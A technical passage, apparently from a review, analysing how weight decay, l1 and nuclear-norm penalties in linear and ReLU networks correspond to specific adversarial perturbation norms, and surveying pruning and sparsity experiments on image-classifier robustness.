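The earlier pair of layers, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), multiply to the identity, although the product of their spectral norms is 100. If the two outputs are class scores and the input is (1, 0), the first class leads by 1. The difference between the rows of the identity, (1, −1), has length √2, so the label stays the same under any l2 change to the input shorter than 1/√2, or about 0.71. A bound that uses only the product of the norms can guarantee no more than 0.0071. Stacking three such pairs of layers leaves the map unchanged but raises the product of the norms to a million.

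The gap comes from the choice of factors, so training can close it by changing them. Replacing both layers with the identity gives the same map and makes the product of norms 1. More generally, if the hidden layers are wide enough, one can split any matrix A into m factors that each have spectral norm ‖A‖^(1/m), by taking the singular value decomposition and giving each layer the m-th root of every singular value. The smallest product of spectral norms over all factorisations of A is therefore the spectral norm of A. In a linear network, a penalty on the product of the norms, when minimised over all factorisations, favours the same maps as a penalty on the spectral norm of the product.

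The two penalties behave differently during training because the norm of the product doesn't depend on how the product is split between the layers. It is the same for diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) as for two identity matrices, so penalizing it does nothing to rebalance the layers. This is harmless in a linear network, where robustness depends only on A, but no longer harmless once there are ReLUs between the layers.

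### Weight decay and the factorisation formula

In this section weight decay means a penalty on the sum of the squares of all the weights. To see what it does to the whole map, fix a matrix A and look for the cheapest weights that produce it. The cost of those weights is the representation cost of A:

R(A) = min over Wₘ⋯W₁ = A of ‖W₁‖_F² + … + ‖Wₘ‖_F²

As Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021) explain in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, minimising the loss plus λ times the sum of squares over the weights is equivalent to minimising the loss plus λR(A) over the maps. For two fully connected layers, the cost is twice the nuclear norm:

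min over W₂W₁ = A of ‖W₁‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F² = 2‖A‖∗

The formula holds if the hidden layer has at least as many units as the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs.

Over all factorizations W₂W₁ = A, the smallest possible value of ‖W₁‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F² is 2‖A‖∗. For single numbers with w₂w₁ = a, the sum w₁² + w₂² is at least 2|a|, with equality when both weights have size √|a|. For a matrix with singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ, the factors W₁ = √Σ Vᵀ and W₂ = U√Σ reach the minimum, because each has a squared Frobenius norm equal to the sum of the singular values. No factorization gives a smaller sum, because ‖W₂W₁‖∗ ≤ ‖W₂‖_F·‖W₁‖_F, which is at most half the sum of the two squares. In the example above, the layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) have a sum of 200.02, while two identity layers have a sum of 4, which is twice the nuclear norm of the identity. Weight decay therefore rebalances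 the layers, which a penalty on the product does not do.

For m fully connected layers with singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of A, Dai and colleagues prove that

R(A) = m · Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/m)

With one layer this is the squared Frobenius norm, which does not penalize rank. As m grows, the exponent falls towards zero and the sum approaches the rank of A. A map with singular values 1 and 1 has the same Frobenius norm as one with singular values √2 and 0, so in a one-layer network the penalty is 2 for both. In a two-layer network the penalty is 2.83 for the rank-one map and 4 for the rank-two map, and in a ten-layer network it is 10.7 for the rank-one map and 20 for the rank-two map.

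With more than two layers, the cost is no longer convex, so the average of two maps with equal cost can have a higher cost. At depth three, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have cost 3, but their average has cost 3.78. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, prove that the cost is also non-convex for ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs.

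If a deep linear network has only one output, its map is a single row w. The only singular value of w is its Euclidean length, so the weight decay penalty is m‖w‖₂^(2/m). At any depth m, this penalty is smaller for rows with a smaller l2 norm.

This case is also evidence against treating low rank as a sign of robustness. The layers that produce a single row with the smallest penalty all have rank one, so weight decay drives the effective rank of every layer to its lowest possible value. But the resulting classifier is the one an l2 penalty would have chosen. In the earlier example with one large and 100 small features, that classifier tolerated an l∞ change of only 0.21, while the best one tolerated 1. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), gradient descent with very small steps also pushes the weight matrices of fully connected linear networks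 towards low rank, even without a penalty.

### How the connections decide which attack is matched

So far every hidden unit has been connected to every input. Dai and colleagues also treat two-layer networks with one output in which hidden unit h is connected only to a set S_h of the inputs and no two connections share a weight. A unit with incoming weights v and outgoing weight u contributes the vector uv to the map, and by the argument for a single number its penalty is at least 2‖uv‖₂. The smallest penalty for the whole map w is twice the smallest total length of vectors that sum to w, where each vector can be nonzero only on the inputs of its own unit.

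This cost is a norm, and its dual norm defines the matching attack. Up to a constant factor, the dual norm of a perturbation δ is the largest Euclidean length of δ restricted to the inputs of any one hidden unit. Weight decay in such a network therefore matches an attack that changes the inputs of each hidden unit by at most ε in Euclidean length.

- If every unit sees the whole image, this is the ordinary l2 attack.
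- If every unit sees a 5 × 5 patch, the attacker may change each patch by length ε, and so may change a large image a great deal in total.
- If every unit sees one pixel, the attacker may change every pixel by ε, which is the l∞ attack.

In a diagonal network, every layer is a diagonal matrix except the last, which adds up the results. Each weight wᵢ of the map is then a product of separate parameters, and the penalty for m layers is m·Σᵢ|wᵢ|^(2/m). With two layers this equals 2‖w‖₁, so weight decay becomes an l1 penalty.

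With several classes, weight decay on a two-layer diagonal network groups the weights by pixel. It penalises twice the sum of the Euclidean lengths of A's columns, where each column holds the weights that all the classes give to one pixel. The l1 norm of the difference between any two rows is at most √2 times that sum. When ten classes all use a pixel equally, this bound is tighter than the joint penalty's by a factor of about 2.2.

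Convolution changes the norm again. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies networks whose filters are as wide as the input and wrap around its edges. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, and convolution then multiplies each wave's coefficient by a separate number. This makes the network diagonal, but acting on Fourier coefficients instead of pixels. Since the transform preserves Euclidean length, the sum of squared weights stays the same, and the penalty is m·Σ|ŵ|^(2/m), where ŵ runs over the Fourier coefficients of w. For two layers, the matching attacker may change each Fourier coefficient of the image by up to ε.

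The following table compares the weight decay penalty for two maps on 784 pixels, both of Euclidean length 1. One puts all its weight on a single pixel, and the other gives every pixel the weight 1/28.

| Two-layer network, one output | Weight decay becomes | Cost of the one-pixel map | Cost of the uniform map | Matching attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2‖w‖₂ | 2 | 2 | l2 |
| Diagonal | 2‖w‖₁ | 2 | 56 | l∞ |
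| Convolutional, full-width filters | 2‖ŵ‖₁ | 56 | 2 | limit on each Fourier coefficient |

An l∞ attack with budget ε shifts the score of the one-pixel map by ε and that of the uniform map by 28ε. Weight decay heavily penalises the more vulnerable uniform map in the diagonal network but favours it just as strongly in the convolutional network. Filters in practical networks are much narrower than the image, and Gunasekar and colleagues point out that this can change the norm.

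Gradient descent has the same biases on separable data even without a penalty. Gunasekar and colleagues assume that the loss is exponential and falls to zero, and that the directions of the weights and gradients converge. Under these assumptions, a fully connected network with one output converges to the separator with the smallest l2 norm, as a linear classifier does, while a two-layer convolutional network converges to the separator whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest l1 norm. For deeper convolutional networks, they prove only that the limit is a stationary point of the corresponding minimization problem, which may have several. The choice of architecture therefore affects which attacks the network resists best, even without a penalty.

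### More depth and the limits of the method

Greater depth makes a diagonal network's map sparser, but not always more robust. Suppose a classifier without a bias is trained on two examples with label +1, at (1, 0, 0.45) and (0, 1, 0.45). The weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2.22) both give each example a margin of 1. Their l1 norms are 2 and 2.22, so the first tolerates an l∞ change of 0.5 and the second 0.45. With two diagonal layers, the weight decay penalty is 4 for the first and 4.44 for the second, which favors the more robust weights. With three layers, the penalties are 6 and 5.11, which favors the sparser weights. The three-layer penalty raises each weight's magnitude to the power 2/3, and exponents below 1 favor zeros more than robustness to l∞ attacks requires. In this example, the sparser weights tolerate a change about a tenth smaller.

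Dai and colleagues also prove that weight decay on a linear network without shared weights can act as an l_p penalty only if 2/p is a positive whole number, so p can be 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. The l∞ norm, which is the penalty that matches an l1 attack, is not among these, so no arrangement of connections in such a network can make weight decay the matched defence against an attacker who concentrates the change on a few pixels.

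Shortcuts around layers, as in residual networks, mix the norms of different depths. Dai and colleagues show that the penalty on a small map approaches that of the shortest path through the network, and the penalty on a large map approaches that of the longest. For example, if a network adds the output of a single layer to that of a two-layer diagonal network, each weight a of the combined map can be split between the two paths. The smallest possible penalty is a² when |a| is at most 1 and 2|a| − 1 when it is larger. Because the penalty on small weights is squared, the shortcut stops it from setting them exactly to zero.

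### Layerwise l1 and nuclear-norm penalties

The penalties that Langenberg and colleagues apply to single layers are not weight decay, but the same method shows what they do in a fully connected linear network. For a sum of l1 norms over m layers, the entrywise l1 norm of a product is at most the product of the l1 norms. Since the average of m positive numbers is at least the m-th root of their product, the layers that produce A must cost at least

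‖W₁‖₁ + … + ‖Wₘ‖₁ ≥ m‖A‖₁^(1/m)

With one output, a network that routes everything through one hidden unit per layer reaches this bound. The layerwise l1 penalty then ranks maps as the joint penalty does, and both match the l∞ attack. With several outputs, only maps of rank one reach the bound. The 2 × 2 identity and the 2 × 2 matrix filled with halves both have an l1 norm of 2, but in a two-layer network the smallest layerwise penalty is 4 for the identity and 2.83 for the matrix of halves. The layerwise l1 penalty therefore also favours low rank, and can favour a dense map over a sparse one.

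By the factorisation formula, the nuclear norm of a layer is half the smallest weight decay of any pair of layers whose product equals it. Penalising the nuclear norms of m layers is therefore equivalent to applying half the weight decay to 2m layers, and the minimum penalty for the whole map is m·Σᵢσᵢ^(1/m). With one output this becomes m‖w‖₂^(1/m), which again increases with the l2 norm. In a linear classifier with two classes and a single score, a nuclear-norm penalty on the layers thus gives the same protection as an l2 penalty and nothing specific to l∞ attacks.

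All of this assumes the penalty covers every layer. If it covers only W₁, the trainer can repeatedly halve W₁ and double W₂, which leaves the map unchanged and brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Langenberg and colleagues penalised only the first layer in several of their experiments. In a linear network, such a penalty would affect the course of training but would not favour one map over another.

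### The attack that the nuclear norm matches

The nuclear norm matches one attack exactly, though not one in common use. Suppose the input is a matrix X, such as a 28 × 28 image, and the classifier's weights form a matrix B of the same shape, so the score is the sum of the products BᵢⱼXᵢⱼ. If the attacker can add any matrix with spectral norm at most ε to X, the worst-case loss of margin is ε‖B‖∗, because the nuclear norm is the dual of the spectral norm.

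Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, prove a general version for regression problems in which the unknown is a matrix, including the completion of partly observed matrices. An adversary may disturb the measurements by any linear map whose output for every matrix B is at most λ‖B‖∗ in the norm used as the loss. The worst-case loss is then exactly the ordinary loss plus λ‖B‖∗. When there is a single measurement, these disturbances are the matrices with a spectral norm of at most λ. For a classifier, the nuclear norm still gives the exact reduction in margin, but it belongs inside the loss, as with any other attack.

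A spectral-norm budget restricts uniform shifts and broad stripes much more than fine-grained patterns, while an l∞ budget restricts them all equally. For example, brightening all 784 pixels of an image by 0.01 gives a perturbation with spectral norm 0.28, but changing each pixel by 0.01 up or down in a pattern with mutually perpendicular rows gives only about 0.053.

For a single example, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by ‖B‖_F under an l2 attack and the margin divided by ‖B‖∗ under a spectral-norm attack, which gives

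spectral-norm distance = l2 distance / effective rank

At a fixed l2 distance, lower rank helps against the spectral-norm attack, just as greater effective sparsity helps against the l∞ attack.

The nuclear norm is a poor measure of vulnerability to an l∞ attack. A 28 × 28 weight image with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has nuclear norm 1, as does one with 1/28 everywhere, so a nuclear-norm penalty treats them equally. Their l1 norms are 1 and 28, the smallest and largest possible for a weight image of this size with Euclidean length 1.

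There is a further mismatch in how people use the penalty. The rows of A stand for classes and its columns for pixels, so the nuclear norm of A does not measure the weights as an image. Its dual describes an attacker who could show each class's score a different perturbation. For a real l2 attack, one can say only that

‖a_y − aₖ‖₂ ≤ √2·σ₁ ≤ √2·‖A‖∗

Suppose each of ten classes has weight 1 on a single pixel of its own. The differences between rows of A have length √2, but the nuclear norm of A is 10, so the bound is ten times too large. For an l∞ attack on 784 pixels, the bound grows by a factor of 28, to 396, while the l1 norm of each difference is 2.

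Bertsimas and Copenhaver also show that whether a penalty exactly matches an attack depends on how the attacker's budget is divided among the examples. In linear regression with an l1 penalty of coefficient λ and a loss equal to the Euclidean length of the error vector, the penalised loss equals the worst-case loss when the attacker may change each feature by a total Euclidean length of up to λ over the whole dataset. If the attacker may instead change every entry by up to λ, as in l∞-adversarial training, the worst-case loss only lies between the penalised losses with coefficients λ and λ√N, where N is the number of examples. These coefficients differ by a factor of 21 for the 442 diabetes patients from the linear case. When the attack and penalty do not match exactly, the robust and penalised problems may have no solution in common, whatever their strengths.

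### Projecting the classifier onto the data

Langenberg and colleagues support their interest in low rank with a theorem about linear classifiers. Suppose all the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space, and let Q be the orthogonal projection onto it. Then replacing the weight vector w with Qw does not change accuracy. If the effective sparsity of Qw is no higher than that of w, the replacement also does not increase the error under an l∞ attack.

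The proof has two steps. For any x in the subspace, Qx = x, and since Q is symmetric, (Qw)·x = w·(Qx) = w·x. Every clean margin is therefore the same as before. The attack now lowers the margin by ε‖Qw‖₁ instead of ε‖w‖₁, so it remains to compare these two norms. Writing s̄ for effective sparsity,

‖Qw‖₁ = s̄(Qw)·‖Qw‖₂ ≤ s̄(w)·‖w‖₂ = ‖w‖₁

because a projection cannot lengthen a vector and s̄(Qw) ≤ s̄(w) by assumption. The published proof prints this assumption the wrong way round, as s̄(Qw) ≥ s̄(w), although its next line requires the direction given in the theorem.

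Without some such condition, the conclusion is false. Suppose the data lie along the direction (2, 1, 1) and w = (1, 0, 0), so that Qw = (2/3, 1/3, 1/3). The input (2, 1, 1) has a score of 2 under both classifiers, but the projection raises the l1 norm from 1 to 4/3, so the tolerated l∞ change falls from 2 to 1.5. Under an l2 attack, the projection raises the tolerated change from 2 to about 2.45, and it can never lower it because ‖Qw‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₂.

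Langenberg and colleagues describe the condition as "not very demanding" and give the example of data that use only the first k coordinates. Projecting then deletes the weights on inputs that are always zero, such as border pixels that are blank in every image. This lowers the l1 norm but need not satisfy the theorem's condition on effective sparsity. If w = (1, 1, 10) and the third input is always zero, the projection lowers the l1 norm from 12 to 2 but raises effective sparsity from 1.19 to 1.41. Robustness requires ‖Qw‖₁ ≤ ‖w‖₁, and the theorem's condition is sufficient for that but not necessary.

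An l1 penalty typically produces weights like those in the counterexample. For data along (2, 1, 1), the weights (1, 0, 0) have the smallest l1 norm of any that give the score 2, and the projection turns them into the weights with the smallest l2 norm. More generally, if w has the smallest l1 norm among all weight vectors with the same scores on the data, then Qw cannot have a smaller one, because it gives those scores too. The projection therefore cannot improve a classifier that a vanishing l1 penalty has already made as robust as possible to l∞ attacks. It also does not change a classifier trained with an l2 penalty, whose weights already lie in the subspace because any component outside it would add to the penalty without changing the loss.

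Langenberg and colleagues move from the theorem to deep linear networks by writing the projected classifier as a product whose first factor, QW₁, has rank at most k. They take this as a reason to look at the rank of the first layer. The gain in the theorem, however, comes from projecting onto the subspace that contains the data. A nuclear-norm penalty lowers the rank of W₁ without reference to the data, so only the training loss can steer W₁ towards that subspace.

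## L1 penalties and sparse weights in nonlinear networks

In a linear classifier, the l1 norm of the weights exactly equals the most an l∞ attacker can reduce the margin per unit of budget. A network with ReLUs between its layers applies different linear maps in different regions of the input space, so no single sum of absolute weights gives its response to an attack. Sparse weights might still help such a network, though the l1 norm no longer measures the effect exactly. Few researchers have tested the l1 penalty on nonlinear networks without adversarial training. Most of the evidence comes from pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, and it applies only partly to the penalty.

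### How the penalty and pruning produce zeros

With learning rate η, a gradient step on the L1-penalised loss changes each weight w by −η(∂L/∂w + λ·sign(w)). If η = 0.1, λ = 0.001 and a weight of 0.05 has no effect on L, the penalty removes 0.0001 per step and the weight reaches zero after 500 steps. A squared penalty λw² instead removes a fixed fraction of the weight at each step, so after 500 steps the weight is still about 0.045.

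Plain gradient steps then make the weight jump back and forth across zero. To get exact zeros, the trainer can use soft thresholding, which takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss and then moves every weight towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero:

w ← sign(w)·max(|w| − ηλ, 0)

Training converges only when the slope of the loss with respect to each non-zero weight has magnitude λ. The penalty therefore also affects large weights, which usually end up smaller than they would without it.

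Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Practitioners usually then retrain the remaining weights without a penalty and repeat the procedure. Pruning the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 at a threshold of 0.1 gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0, while soft thresholding by 0.1 gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Both methods zero the same weight, but the l1 norm is 0.7 after pruning and 0.5 after soft thresholding.

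Pruning experiments isolate the effect of sparsity fairly well, but they leave out the shrinkage that an l1 penalty adds. As in a linear classifier, uniform shrinkage does not improve robustness by itself. Halving the weights of every layer in a ReLU network without biases multiplies all the class scores by the same factor, so the predicted label stays the same for every input, including adversarial ones. Shrinkage can still affect training, including which weights reach zero.

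### Guo and colleagues' theorem on random deletions

Guo and colleagues' theoretical case for sparsity, in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, rests on the local Lipschitz constant. Let g_y(x) be the score of the predicted class and g_k(x) that of a rival class k. Let L_k be the largest rate at which the difference between them can change near x, per unit of perturbation in the attacker's norm. No perturbation changes the label if it stays in that neighbourhood and is shorter than

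min over k ≠ y of (g_y(x) − g_k(x)) / L_k

A smaller L_k therefore guarantees a larger tolerance, provided the predicted class keeps its lead.

Theorem 3.3 of the paper considers a ReLU network in which each weight of hidden layer j is set to zero independently with probability αⱼ. Averaged over these random deletions,

E[L_k] ≤ c·(1 − h(α₁, α₂, …; x))

Here c is a product of norms computed before any deletion, and the function h increases with every αⱼ. For l2 attacks, each hidden layer contributes its Frobenius norm to c. For l∞ attacks, it contributes the largest l1 norm of the weights that feed any one unit. More deletion lowers the bound, so Guo and colleagues conclude that suitably sparser networks should be more robust.

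The guaranteed reduction is tiny for a network of ordinary size. In the published proof sketch, h is a lower bound on the probability that the deletions switch off every unit in the last hidden layer, which makes the scores constant. Suppose that layer has 100 units with 300 inputs each, half of those inputs are already zero, and deletion removes 90% of the weights. A given unit then loses all its inputs with probability 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million, and all 100 units must lose theirs at once.

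A simpler calculation from the same assumptions gives a much larger reduction. Random deletion multiplies a layer's expected squared Frobenius norm by 1 − α, so deleting 90% of the weights cuts the layer's contribution to the bound to at most about 32% of its original value.

In practice, pruning removes the smallest weights rather than random ones, and these contribute least to the norm. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, removing the smallest 90% leaves the Frobenius norm at about 66% of its original value. Removing any set of weights cannot increase the norm. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, use this fact to prove a bound that needs no assumption about randomness. They study reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to choose, but the bound depends only on the network's weights. They add that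 the guarantee holds only while the remaining weights stay fixed, since retraining can enlarge them, and that the bound can be loose.

A lower bound on sensitivity would be more useful here, because an upper bound can fall while the network becomes more sensitive. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has Frobenius norm 2 and stretches every vector by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Replacing the −1 with zero lowers the Frobenius norm to 1.73 but raises the largest stretch to 1.62, because the deleted weight had partly cancelled the effect of the others.

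Deleting weights can also reduce the lead g_y(x) − g_k(x), an effect the theorem does not cover. Deleting a random 90% of the weights in one layer of a linear network reduces the expected lead to 10% of its former value, but the Frobenius bound only to about 32%. The tolerance computed from these two figures therefore falls to less than a third of its former value. Retraining can restore the lead, but it may do so by enlarging the remaining weights.

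The l1 penalty fits this theory at least as well as pruning does, because it directly lowers the l1 norms that appear in c for l∞ attacks. The objection about the lead applies equally to the l1 penalty, since smaller weights also bring the class scores closer together.

### Robustness rises with sparsity and then falls

The case for sparsity therefore depends mainly on experiments. On MNIST, Guo and colleagues trained LeNet-300-100, which has fully connected hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and LeNet-5, which has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10, they trained a 14-layer convolutional network similar to VGG and a residual network, ResNet-32. They pruned and retrained these networks in rounds, as they had done with linear classifiers. They tested the networks with two l∞ attacks, FGSM and a version with a random first step, and two l2 attacks, DeepFool and the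 Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a short perturbation by minimising a function of its length and the class scores.

In all four networks, robustness to both kinds of attack rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell. This differs from the linear case, where pruning helped against l∞ attacks but left the l2 distance about the same or slightly smaller. Retraining after each round gave the pruned networks more training than the dense ones, which complicates the comparison, though on MNIST, at least, the dense networks' training loss had already stopped falling.

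A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the experiments did not reflect the bounds, and doubted the proof because robustness dropped so sharply beyond the threshold. The drop is consistent with the theorem, which limits only L_k and allows the lead to shrink faster, but the theorem does not predict where the threshold lies.

To study very sparse networks, Guo and colleagues also tested two published models compressed by an earlier pruning method, along with their dense counterparts. In a separate experiment, they trained MNIST networks with an l1 penalty on the activations, the hidden units' outputs. This penalty needs no attack, but it is not a weight penalty because it depends on the images as well as the weights. The table shows both sets of results. The l2 distance is the average DeepFool found, with misclassified images counted as zero.

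| Network | Share of zeros | Accuracy under FGSM | Mean l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | none of the weights | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, pruned | 98.21% of weights | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, dense | none of the weights | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, pruned | 99.07% of weights | 67.9% | 1.74 |
| LeNet-300-100, no activation penalty | 45.25% of activations | 28.6% | 1.32 |
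| LeNet-300-100, activation penalty | 75.92% of activations | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100, stronger activation penalty | 95.22% of activations | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5, no activation penalty | 51.26% of activations | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5, activation penalty | 97.54% of activations | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5, stronger activation penalty | 99.64% of activations | 67.4% | 2.08 |

The heavily pruned LeNet-300-100 gained almost 12 points under FGSM, but its l2 distance fell by a fifth. This may be because sparse weights favour l∞ robustness over l2 robustness, as they do in a linear classifier, or because FGSM, which takes only one step, missed adversarial examples that a stronger l∞ attack would find. The heavily pruned LeNet-5 did worse on both measures.

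A moderate activation penalty improved both measures in both networks without lowering clean accuracy. A stronger penalty made both measures worse in both networks than having no penalty, although LeNet-5's clean accuracy was still 99.10%, compared with 99.11% without a penalty. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. In their conclusion, Guo and colleagues credit "l1 regularization of weight tensors" with producing useful sparsity, but the l1 penalty in these experiments acts on activations.

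### Conflicting results from pruning

*Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) reported that pruned networks kept their original accuracy but became more vulnerable to attack. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021) pointed out that Guo and colleagues (2018) had used only one perturbation budget and one pruning method, too few to support a general claim.

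Merkle and colleagues compared nine pruning methods on four networks without adversarial training. In each round, they removed half of the remaining weights and retrained the rest. They attacked each network with PGD for l∞, the Carlini–Wagner attack for l2, and an l0 attack that limits the number of changed pixels, each at four budgets. The following figures are for ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with pruning that removed the smallest weights in the whole network.

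| Weights remaining | Clean accuracy | l∞ attack, ε = 0.125/255 | l∞ attack, ε = 1/255 | l0 attack, 170 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.6% | 74.6% | 34.8% | 27.7% |
| 1/2 | 86.2% | 75.0% | 37.7% | 31.0% |
| 1/4 | 86.6% | 75.2% | 34.7% | 26.4% |
| 1/8 | 86.8% | 74.6% | 25.8% | 18.3% |
| 1/16 | 86.0% | 72.2% | 15.8% | 10.2% |

Removing half the weights gave a small gain of three points, or about eight of this network's 256 test images per run, averaged over five runs. Removing 15/16 of the weights lowered accuracy under the stronger l∞ attack by 19 points, even though clean accuracy was slightly higher than in the dense network. This loss barely shows at the smaller attack budget, which supports the objection to testing at a single budget.

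These figures suggest that both 2018 studies could be right about the networks they tested, since the effect of pruning reverses as more weights are removed. The effect also depends on what is pruned and on the attack. For l2 attacks, Merkle and colleagues found that at least one pruning method improved on the unpruned network even at high compression, and that methods that removed whole filters did best.

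*On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also reports that removing filters or whole layers made convolutional networks more robust, using only clean images. But when Barsbey and colleagues removed structures from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and then fine-tuned it, robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy. The two results need not conflict, because a network that is already robust has more robustness to lose.

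The largest recent gains come from Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*. Their method aims to make a classifier work on unfamiliar styles of image, such as cartoons when it was trained on other styles. It freezes a trained network's weights and learns which to keep, favouring those whose gradients have the same sign across the training styles. They compared a dense network with one that had lost 80% of its weights, and used adversarial training on neither.

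Under PGD with a budget of 2/255, the dense network had 35.5% accuracy on the training styles of the PACS dataset, and the sparse network had 69.3%. On the OfficeHome dataset, the dense network had 19.1% and the sparse one 34.5%, although the sparse network had lower clean accuracy. At 8/255 both networks misclassified most images. The dense network's accuracy fell to 5.7% on PACS and 2.5% on OfficeHome, and the sparse network's fell to 12.4% and 4.1%.

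Retraining cannot explain these gains, because the remaining weights never change. But Sazdar and colleagues did not attack a network pruned to the same sparsity by another criterion, so the gains may come from which weights were removed rather than how many. They suggest that weights sensitive to style may also be the ones an attacker exploits, though they note that these are distinct properties. The attack used at most ten steps, and they ran no gradient-free attack to rule out gradient masking.

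### Tests of a sparsity penalty

Goodfellow and colleagues tested an l1 weight penalty on a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. A first-layer coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and smaller ones gave no regularisation benefit. Although 0.0025 is much smaller than an ε of 0.25, the penalty adds up over all the hidden units. A first layer that connects 784 pixels to 240 units has at least 188,160 weights. If their average magnitude is 0.01, the sum is about 1,880 and the penalty about 4.7. Guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3, so training could lower the total by setting the whole layer to zero.

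The experiment is weaker evidence about robustness than it first appears. "Regularisation benefit" normally means lower error on clean test images, and Goodfellow and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for the penalised networks. They report both measures for adversarial training, which lowered clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84% in the original network. In a larger network, it reached an average clean test error of 0.78% and cut error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The penalty also applied only to the first layer. Maxout units, like ReLUs, pass on a change of scale, so later layers can compensate for smaller first-layer weights, as they can in a linear network.

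In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) use the penalty to aid adversarial training rather than replace it. They start by bounding the local Lipschitz constant by the product of the layers' norms, and they use "sparsity" to mean weights close to zero as well as weights equal to zero. They also apply the bound with an l0 "norm", which counts non-zero weights, but their theorem covers only the norms that match l2 and l∞ attacks. A network with few non-zero weights can still have a large bound if those weights are large.

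They adversarially trained networks, pruned them in one step and adversarially trained them again, then measured accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a dense ResNet18 scored 49.4%. Removing the smallest 60% of its weights gave 49.6%, and removing 90% gave 47.1%. For VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, all twelve combinations of pruning method and pruning rate scored below the dense network's 44.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, removing 90% of ResNet18's weights raised accuracy from 14.4% to 17.3%. Pruning can preserve the robustness that adversarial training has produced, and sometimes add a little, but these experiments cannot show whether sparsity alone would produce it.

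Wang, Liao and colleagues propose inverse weights inheritance, which finds a small subnetwork by pruning, trains it adversarially, copies its weights back into the full network, resets the other weights to their initial values, and continues adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 this raised VGG16 from 44.7% to as much as 47.6%, and ResNet18 from 49.4% to 50.3%. The final network is not sparse, but its weights were closer to zero than after ordinary adversarial training. They also tried to make large networks sparse by adding a term to the loss, as a weight penalty does, and report that "it failed". In their experiments, how the weights became small mattered, even with adversarial training.

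An l1 penalty can still be useful alongside adversarial training. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018), a four-layer ReLU network was trained on MNIST with PGD examples and an l1 penalty, and the gap between its test and training errors under attack shrank as the penalty coefficient λ increased. A strong penalty can also shrink this gap by raising the training error, so a smaller gap does not imply a smaller test error. Langenberg and colleagues used the penalty without adversarial training and reported lower fooling ratios on MNIST, but their best results combined it with a penalty on rank.

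## Nuclear-norm penalties and low-rank weights in nonlinear networks

In a linear network with one output, low rank adds no protection beyond that of an l2 penalty, but Langenberg and colleagues found rank penalties useful in two small nonlinear networks. Within a year, another group found no benefit from low rank in a much larger network, and researchers later explained how low rank can do harm.

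Soft thresholding works for a nuclear-norm penalty too, but on singular values instead of weights. After each ordinary gradient step, it replaces every singular value σᵢ of the layer with

max(σᵢ − ηλ, 0)

Small singular values shrink to zero, which lowers the rank. The large ones also shrink by the same amount, which can make the layer less sensitive even if the lower rank contributes nothing.

### Two small networks

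The first network classified MNIST digits. It had five hidden layers of 20 units and about 17,500 weights. It used tanh, a smooth function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, instead of the ReLU. The second network classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes. It had two convolutional layers with 32 filters each, a layer of 128 tanh units and an output layer.

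Langenberg and colleagues attacked both networks with an l∞ budget of 0.05, at which the fooling ratio of the undefended networks was just below 100%. They used FGSM, PGD with 20 steps of size 0.005, and a five-step gradient method that three of them had published earlier. They note that FGSM and PGD often find similar perturbations at such small budgets because the decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image.

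On the MNIST network, they began by penalising only the first layer, which had changed most under adversarial training. An l1 penalty with λ = 0.01 substantially lowered the fooling ratio, as did combinations of the l1 and nuclear-norm penalties. They then penalised the l1 norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which lowered the effective rank of the first three layers at once. Combining this joint penalty with an l1 penalty on the first layer reduced the fooling ratio further than penalising the first layer alone. They plot fooling ratios only as curves over training, so the exact size of these gains is hard to state.

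The l1 penalty alone also lowered the effective rank of the first layer, which surprised the researchers. This can happen, for example, when the penalty sets all the weights of some hidden units to zero, which removes their rows from the weight matrix. The MNIST results therefore do not separate the effect of sparsity from that of low rank.

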